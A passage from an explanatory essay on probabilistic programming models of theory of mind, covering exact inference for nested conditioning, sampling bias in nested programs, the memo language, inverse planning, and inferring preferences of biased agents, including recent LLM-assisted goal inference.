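2. When the interpreter calls itself, the algorithm checks whether the same piece of program has already come up with the same inputs. If so, it links to the existing subproblem. If not, it adds a new one to its list of work.
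3. The links form a graph, which Stuhlmüller and Goodman call a factored sum-product network. Sums combine alternative ways of reaching a result, products combine steps that must all happen, and references point to the answers of other subproblems.
4. The graph is equivalent to a system of equations. The algorithm groups equations that depend on one another and solves the groups in order, so that each group's inputs are ready when it needs them.

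The equations are necessary because of conditioning. A rejection sampler that fails calls itself again with the same inputs, so its answer depends on itself, and simply storing answers would lead to an endless loop. Ben and the biased coin make a good example. Let h be the probability that he reports heads. On any try, he gets two heads with probability 0.81, and with probability 0.18 the flips differ and he starts again:

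h = 0.81 + 0.18h

Fixed-point iteration solves this equation by starting with a guess and repeatedly substituting the result into the right-hand side. Starting from 0, it gives 0.81, 0.956, 0.982 and 0.987, approaching the exact answer of 0.988. The equation replaces the repeated tries, so no sampling is needed.

Stuhlmüller and Goodman tested the algorithm on a version of their implicature model. Running time grew linearly with the depth of reasoning, because each level added a similar number of new subproblems. Expected time grew exponentially for rejection sampling and for a Markov chain Monte Carlo method, which explores possibilities by making small random changes. They also tested the algorithm on a model of a rope-pulling contest, which has no nesting. It returned the exact answer in about six seconds, while the Markov chain method had trouble moving between separate clusters of likely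 explanations.

Stuhlmüller and Goodman also ran a probabilistic version of the islanders puzzle with four people, all blue-eyed. In the algorithm's results, all four were highly likely to leave on the fourth day, which matches the logical solution. The sampling methods couldn't handle even this small population. Merging helps a lot here because islanders with the same eye color are in the same position, so one calculation works for all of them, including the islanders that other islanders imagine.

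The method can still be slow even though its running time grows only linearly with depth, because it has to keep track of every distinct subproblem, and there may be a great many even when the nesting is shallow. It can handle tic-tac-toe, but Go has far too many positions. The method also needs discrete choices, so it can't directly handle a coin whose weight might be any number between 0 and 1.

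### When sampling gives the wrong answer

For larger or continuous models, researchers usually go back to sampling. In an ordinary program, the estimate is guaranteed to approach the right answer as the number of samples grows. Rainforth (2018), in *Nesting Probabilistic Programs*, proved that this guarantee can fail in nested programs if each inner problem gets only a fixed amount of computation.

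In the coin example, suppose Ben has time for only two tries, and if neither gives a match he reports the first flip of one of them. With the biased coin he then reports heads with probability 0.972 instead of 0.988, and Ann's overall prediction is 0.736 instead of 0.744. Simulating Ben a million times would give Ann a very precise estimate of 0.736, but to get closer to 0.744 she has to give him more tries in each simulation.

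Rainforth found an error of this kind in Anglican, a probabilistic programming language in the same tradition as Church. On a simple nested model, Anglican's results differed substantially from a reference calculation that used five million outer samples and a thousand inner samples for each. The results were close to those one would get by ignoring the inner condition. By default, Anglican was in effect using two inner samples, however long the outer program ran.

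The remedy is to increase the number of inner samples as the outer program runs. Rainforth proposed using more samples only for new inner calls, so that the computer never has to add samples to earlier ones, and showed that under the recommended settings this at most doubles the bias in the long run. Even with the best division of effort, cutting the mean squared error to a tenth takes about 10 times as much computation without nesting, 32 times with one nested level and 100 times with two.

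This result is easy to misread, partly because Rainforth calls the problem "nested inference" and uses "nested conditioning" for a different operation that existing systems handled correctly. The bias comes from cutting the inner reasoning short and doesn't arise when the inner answers are exact. It therefore doesn't affect the 2012 algorithm or rejection sampling that repeats until it succeeds, which can always be nested, according to probmods.

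### A language for thinking about thinking

Even with exact computation, a programmer can easily write the wrong model. Chandra and colleagues show this with a version of the bar game in which Zoe looks for Ali and assigns a utility of 10 to meeting him. If the programmer puts both choices in one program and gives extra weight to the runs in which they meet, the program wrongly predicts a nearly 100 percent chance of meeting, even though Zoe doesn't know where Ali is.

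Suppose there are two bars, and Ali goes to Tony's Tavern with probability 0.6. The flattened program sends Zoe there with probability 0.6 too. If Zoe weighed her expected utility instead, she would go there with probability 0.88, and they would meet with probability 0.58. The flattened program in effect lets her choose Ali's bar as well as her own. The textbook speaker who prefers "all" after seeing only two of three apples makes the same mistake, because her choice of words affects which state she imagines.

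Such errors are sometimes hard to spot. *Theories of Mind as Languages of Thought for Thought about Thought*, a shorter paper by Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and Tenenbaum, gives an example in which Zoe wants to avoid Ali. The flattened program wrongly predicts that they will never meet, but its probabilities for Zoe's own choice are correct, so only someone who asked about the meeting would notice the error.

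Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Domain-Specific Probabilistic Programming Language for Reasoning about Reasoning*, introduced a language called memo to prevent these mistakes and make the models faster. In memo, every choice belongs to a named agent, and words such as `thinks`, `chooses` and `observes` keep what Zoe believes about Ali separate from what Ali does:

```
Zoe: thinks[
    Ali: chooses(bar in Bars, wpp=popularity(bar))
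]
Zoe: chooses(bar in Bars, wpp=exp(E[10 if bar == Ali.bar else 0]))
```

Here `wpp` means "with probability proportional to", and `E` averages over Zoe's uncertainty. Without the `E`, Zoe's choice would depend on a fact she doesn't know, and memo would not run the program.

memo also translates models into operations on large arrays of numbers, which graphics processors can carry out in parallel. MIT's *memo Helps Researchers Model How Minds Think About Other Minds* reports programs up to three times shorter and, in some cases, 3,000 times faster or more. That is a best case, but even a much smaller speedup would matter to researchers whose models took days to run. Like the 2012 algorithm, memo can calculate probabilities directly, without sampling. It therefore avoids the bias that Rainforth found, though the cost of covering every combination of possibilities still limits how large such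 models can get.

In their 2026 paper, Chandra and colleagues also propose that memo itself is a model of an adult's theory of mind. A program describes one social situation, while the language determines which situations a person can think about. For example, a version of memo without `thinks` and `observes` could still represent what people know and choose, but not that someone believes something false. That version might describe how a three-year-old understands other people. This is a good way to state such hypotheses precisely, but memo's rules were designed to prevent programming mistakes, and their usefulness for that isn't evidence that people's minds contain anything similar.

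## From interpreting speakers to inferring what people want

A listener reasons backward from words to the state of the world. You can reason backward in the same way from a friend's choice of café to what she wants. Replace the words in the listener's equation with an action, and the state of the world with her preferences:

P(preferences | action) ∝ P(action | preferences) × P(preferences)

Preference inference means working out what an agent wants from what it does, given a model of how it chooses. That model can be the soft-max rule used for the speaker, with the value of a meal replacing the informativeness of a word.

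Suppose Maya goes to café A rather than café B. Her favorite is worth 1 to her and the other is worth 0. Let α = 2, and suppose you start with even odds on which she prefers. If she knows both are open, she picks her favorite with probability e²/(e² + 1), or 0.88, so after seeing her choice you should be 88 percent sure she prefers A. But if she thinks B is closed, she will go to A whichever she prefers.

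| What Maya believes | Chance she picks A if she prefers A | Chance she picks A if she prefers B | Probability that she prefers A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows both are open | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 0.3 chance she wrongly thinks B is closed | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| Surely thinks B is closed | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |

Her ignorance weakens the inference about what she wants, just as a speaker's limited access weakens an implicature.

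Watching her for longer may not help, because repeated visits average out random slips but not a lasting false belief. If she goes to A five times in a row, an observer who assumes that she knows both cafés are open will be over 99.99 percent sure that she prefers A. An observer who allows a 0.3 chance that she has wrongly believed all along that B is closed should be only 69 percent sure.

### Inverse planning

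Psychologists had already built models of this kind. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, 2012), an MIT doctoral thesis, argues that people understand one another by inverse planning. It draws on Baker's papers with Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum. On this view, an observer has a rough model of how beliefs and desires lead to plans, and uses Bayes' rule to infer the beliefs and desires behind someone's actions. In one task from this line of work, a student crosses a campus to buy lunch from one of several food trucks, some of which are out of sight. If she walks around a building, looks, and comes back to the first truck, she was probably hoping for a different one. Observers have to infer her beliefs and desires together, because neither explains the walk alone.

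Baker modeled the planner as approximately rational given her beliefs. This model allows for ignorance, but not for someone who makes a plan and then abandons it when tempted.

### Ignorant and inconsistent diners

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) extended the model to people who lack information or choose inconsistently. It gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model that treats each cigarette as a choice plus random noise may predict this person's behavior well but still infer the wrong values.

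They represent temptation with hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies the value of a reward d steps away by 1/(1 + kd), where k sets how impatient the person is. If k = 1 and each step is a day, $110 tomorrow feels like $55, so the person prefers $100 now. But $110 in 31 days feels like $3.44 and $100 in 30 days feels like $3.23, so the person plans to wait for the $110. On the thirtieth day, they will change their mind and take the $100.

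In the main scenario, Alice sets off along the shortest route to a vegetarian café, comes to a donut store on the way, and eats there. This would be strange if she simply wanted the vegetarian meal. It would also be strange if she simply wanted donuts, because an identical donut store was closer to where she started.

Discounting explains why Alice set out for the café but ate donuts. Suppose donuts are worth 10 and the vegetarian meal 20, with the donut store three steps away and the café five. At the start, the donuts feel like 10/4 = 2.5 and the meal like 20/6 = 3.3, so Alice heads for the café. At the door of the donut store, the donuts are worth the full 10, and the meal, two steps further on, feels like only 6.7. With these distances and donuts worth 10, the meal must be worth more than 15 for her to set out for the café, and less than 30 for her to stop for donuts on the way. So Alice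 probably values the vegetarian meal more, even though she ate donuts.

Evans and colleagues call Alice Naive because she doesn't foresee her change of mind. Beth has similar preferences but is Sophisticated. She knows she would give in, so she takes a longer route that avoids the store. If that route takes six steps, she values the meal at 2.9 at the start, which is more than the 2.5 for the donuts she would otherwise end up eating.

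The two differ by one argument in the program, simplified here:

```
choose(state, delay):
    action = pick any available action
    weight this run by exp(α × value(state, action, delay))
    return action

value(state, action, delay):
    if state is final, return 0
    now   = utility(state, action) / (1 + k × delay)
    next  = the state that action leads to
    later = average of value(next, choose(next, delay + 1), delay + 1)
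    return now + later
```

Alice plans with `choose(next, delay + 1)`, whereas Beth uses `choose(next, 0)` because she knows the delay will be zero when she makes that choice. Each plan contains a model of another chooser, as in nested conditioning, but here the other chooser is the planner's own future self.

The model represents false beliefs as it did for the partly informed speaker. The diner has a probability distribution over which restaurants are open, updates it as she sees more, and averages utility over it. The observer's program then infers her utilities, her beliefs, α, k, and whether she is Naive, Sophisticated or doesn't discount. It often finds several good explanations. If Beth's route passes near a closed noodle shop, she may have chosen that route to avoid donuts, or because she wanted noodles and didn't know the shop was closed.

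Evans and colleagues compared the model with human judgments in three experiments. In the first, 120 participants knew that the diner had accurate information and had already seen evidence that the diner liked the vegetarian café. They rated four explanations for a walk like Alice's or Beth's. Giving in to temptation was rated highest for Alice's walk, and avoiding temptation was rated highest for Beth's.

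In the second, participants had no such background and wrote their own explanations, 31 for Alice's walk and 40 for Beth's. The model's three leading explanations for each walk matched the participants'. Explanations based on false beliefs and ordinary preferences did better than those based on temptation, which work only within a narrow range of utilities.

In the third, 50 participants saw a diner choose donuts twice and the vegetarian café once, by Beth's route. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the diner preferred the vegetarian café, and 54 percent of participants said so. The reported 95 percent margin of 7 points either way includes an even split, and it looks too small. If each of 50 people gave one answer, 7 points is about one standard error, and a 95 percent margin would be about 14. The model's 0.59 is also a different kind of number from the 54 percent, because it measures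 confidence rather than the share of people who chose the vegetarian café. If every participant had been 59 percent confident in the vegetarian café, all of them might have chosen it.

The third experiment is still some evidence that people don't equate what someone chooses most with what she values most, since if they did, nearly everyone should have said donuts. But it doesn't show that the model is accurate, because nobody can check the answers against what the fictional diners really want. Evans and colleagues list finding an alternative to human judgment as a priority.

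Evans, Stuhlmüller and two co-authors (2016) turned the approach into an online textbook, *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, with code that runs in the browser. It covers rational and biased agents, including agents that see only part of their surroundings. It uses the same soft-max rule as the implicature paper and, like the nested-conditioning paper, writes each agent as a program that an observer's program can run and condition on.

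### Can behavior separate wants from mistakes?

All of this assumes that an observer can tell preferences apart from errors in pursuing them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behavior alone never allows this:

1. What a person does depends on what she wants and on how she turns wants into actions, including all her biases. Armstrong and Mindermann call these the reward function and the planner. An observer sees neither.
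2. Suppose that the observer nevertheless knows exactly what she would do in every situation.
3. For any set of wants, some planner would produce exactly that behavior. So behavior rules out no set of wants, and more observation can't help.
4. Preferring simple explanations doesn't help either. Some of the simplest are absurd: she wants nothing and just acts this way, or she wants the opposite of everything she does and always picks the worst option. And if you take the correct explanation and reverse both the wants and the planner, the result is about equally simple.
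5. The observer therefore needs assumptions that behavior can't supply, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions.

Maya's choices illustrate the reversal in step 4. If she prefers A and α = 2, she picks A 88 percent of the time. She would do the same if she preferred B and α were −2, meaning she tends to pick what she likes least. If you thought the two values of α equally likely, you would stay at 50–50 about her preference however many lunches you watched. You can infer her preference only by assuming that α is positive, which is very reasonable but doesn't come from her behavior.

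The argument is sound. Step 3 is trivially true, because a planner can ignore wants altogether. In step 4, simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest program that describes something, and that length depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann also think that sensible explanations are more complex than the absurd ones, but they offer only informal support for this conjecture. The conclusion doesn't depend on it, since reversing an explanation takes little more than two minus signs.

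Defenders of preference inference can reply that specific assumptions about beliefs and biases make it possible to separate preferences from both. Evans and colleagues allow false beliefs only in people who revise them sensibly, allow only hyperbolic impatience, and never allow a negative α. Under these assumptions, Alice's walk is evidence of how much she values the vegetarian meal.

This reply accepts the objection's conclusion, because the assumptions come from psychology and common sense. Armstrong and Mindermann would probably welcome it. They point out that people often agree about what others want and what mistakes they make, so people must share such assumptions. The assumptions could still be wrong. If Maya goes to A out of habit, a model that leaves out habit will attribute her visits to something else, most likely a liking for A, and more visits can increase the probability it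 assigns to the wrong answer.

However, *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) proves that in a certain class of yes-or-no decisions, preferences are easier to identify when the decisions are more uncertain, even if the person doesn't decide optimally. For example, a doctor might treat patients whenever the chance of illness is high enough. An observer can learn how she weighs a missed illness against a needless treatment from her decisions in borderline cases, but not from those about patients who are obviously sick or obviously well. Maya's case is different because the observer doesn't know what she believes.

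### People who act in order to teach

People sometimes choose actions to inform others, as speakers choose words, although Maya isn't doing so. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning models such informative action as a game in which a person and a robot receive the same payoff, but only the person knows what earns it. The person therefore has a reason to act in ways that help the robot learn what does.

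Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, describe a robot that watches someone walk in order to learn whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is, a literal person, who only wants to reach her destination, takes the grass or the pavement equally often, while a pedagogic person, who wants to teach the robot, always takes the grass. Suppose the robot starts with even odds that grass is allowed and sees her take the pavement. The probability that it is allowed falls to 1/3 if the robot assumes she is literal, and to zero if it assumes she is pedagogic. The pedagogic inference works like the one from "some" to "not all", because the robot assumes she would have done the more informative thing if she could.

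The stronger inference is risky. If grass is allowed and she isn't teaching, she takes the pavement half the time, and the pedagogic robot becomes certain of something false. Milli and Dragan prove that this mismatch is never better than the opposite one, whatever the task:

- A literal robot does at least as well with a pedagogic person as with a literal one, because the pedagogic person has adapted to it.
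- With a literal person, a literal robot does at least as well as a pedagogic one, because it has the right model of her.

So a literal robot with a pedagogic person does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a literal person.

They then used data from an earlier experiment in which 60 participants moved around a grid with safe and dangerous colors. Some played only for their own points, while others knew that a learner would watch them. The theory predicts that the pedagogic robot will do best with people who are trying to teach. It did slightly worse than the literal robot, though the difference was not significant. One reason may be that people don't all teach as the model predicts. Only 70 percent of those in the teaching condition fit the pedagogic model better than the literal one. In simulations, this variation lowered the pedagogic robot's accuracy to 90 percent, too small a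 drop to explain the whole result.

A better model of behavior won't necessarily fix this. Milli and Dragan construct a case with nine observed actions in which one model predicts the actions four times as well as another but gives a lower probability to the wants behind them, 0.125 against 0.148. (The second figure corrects a misprinted exponent in the paper.) The example depends on the observer assuming that two wants are equally common, when one of them lies behind six of the nine actions. With the right base rate, the model that predicts the actions better also infers the wants better, 0.148 to 0.128. But when both models are wrong, the problem can arise even with the right base rate, because a model can improve by predicting aspects of behavior that have nothing to do with what people want.

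### AI systems that infer goals

Evans and colleagues had AI in mind when they wrote about Alice and Beth. They argued that people will delegate choices to AI systems only if the systems reliably act on their preferences, and that it would be better for the systems to learn these preferences because they are hard to specify by hand. In slides for a talk on the paper, they gave the long-term goal as helping people make high-stakes decisions in novel circumstances. They described the paper as only a first step.

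Another limitation of the models so far is that a person has to write down every preference and belief the observer might consider. Several groups now use language models to generate these possibilities and still use Bayes' rule to weigh them.

Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025), in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, tested this on a diner who walks toward a Japanese restaurant, finds it closed, and goes back to a Chinese one, although a Mexican one is open. The diner probably likes Japanese food best, then Chinese, then Mexican. When they asked the language model GPT-4o directly, it gave this ranking a probability of 1.2 percent. When GPT-4o instead estimated how likely each move was under each of 20 hypotheses, and the program combined the estimates, the probability rose to 48.4 percent. This combined estimate was only 0.3 percent when the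 Japanese restaurant was open and the diner left anyway.

On a harder test about people searching an apartment for objects, the method raised GPT-4's accuracy in inferring goals from 34 to 67.5 percent, compared with 74 percent for humans. The gain was smallest when the person had a false belief, which is when inferring what they want depends most on a good model of their beliefs. In those cases, accuracy rose from 42.7 to 46.6 percent, while humans scored 76.7 percent.

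AutoToM, a system from Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), also chooses the structure of the model. It starts with as few mental variables as possible, then adds others, such as beliefs, or looks further back in time until it is certain enough of its answer to stop. Across five benchmarks it averaged 80.9 percent, compared with 63.4 percent for GPT-4o alone and 82.7 percent for a version with hand-specified models. But certainty is a doubtful stopping rule. The observer who ignored Maya's possible false belief was the more certain of the two, and the AutoToM team reports that the system sometimes leaves out variables that matter.

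In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) had a language model write a program for each situation, including the food-truck task. Bayesian inference on these programs matched human judgments better than OpenAI's o3 did. When a language model did the inference on the same programs, the match was significantly worse, which is good evidence that the explicit calculation helped. All these comparisons used models from 2025 or earlier, so they don't show how much explicit calculation would add to current ones.

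The same division of labor is now used in robotics. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) describes a robot that builds something with a person without knowing her goal. A language model predicts what she would do under each possible goal and compares this with what she did. The robot uses the resulting probabilities to plan and to talk to her.

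These systems developed mainly from inverse planning, and they address only half of the problem Evans and colleagues posed. AutoToM and Ying and colleagues' system can represent a diner who doesn't know the noodle shop is closed, but neither has a variable for temptation, so they can't explicitly represent Alice.

*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) models people's behavior without inferring what they want. A language model proposes short programs that might describe someone's behavior, and Bayesian inference gives more weight to those that match their past actions. This can predict their next actions well. But a program can describe Alice going to the donut store every day without representing that she would rather have had the vegetarian meal.
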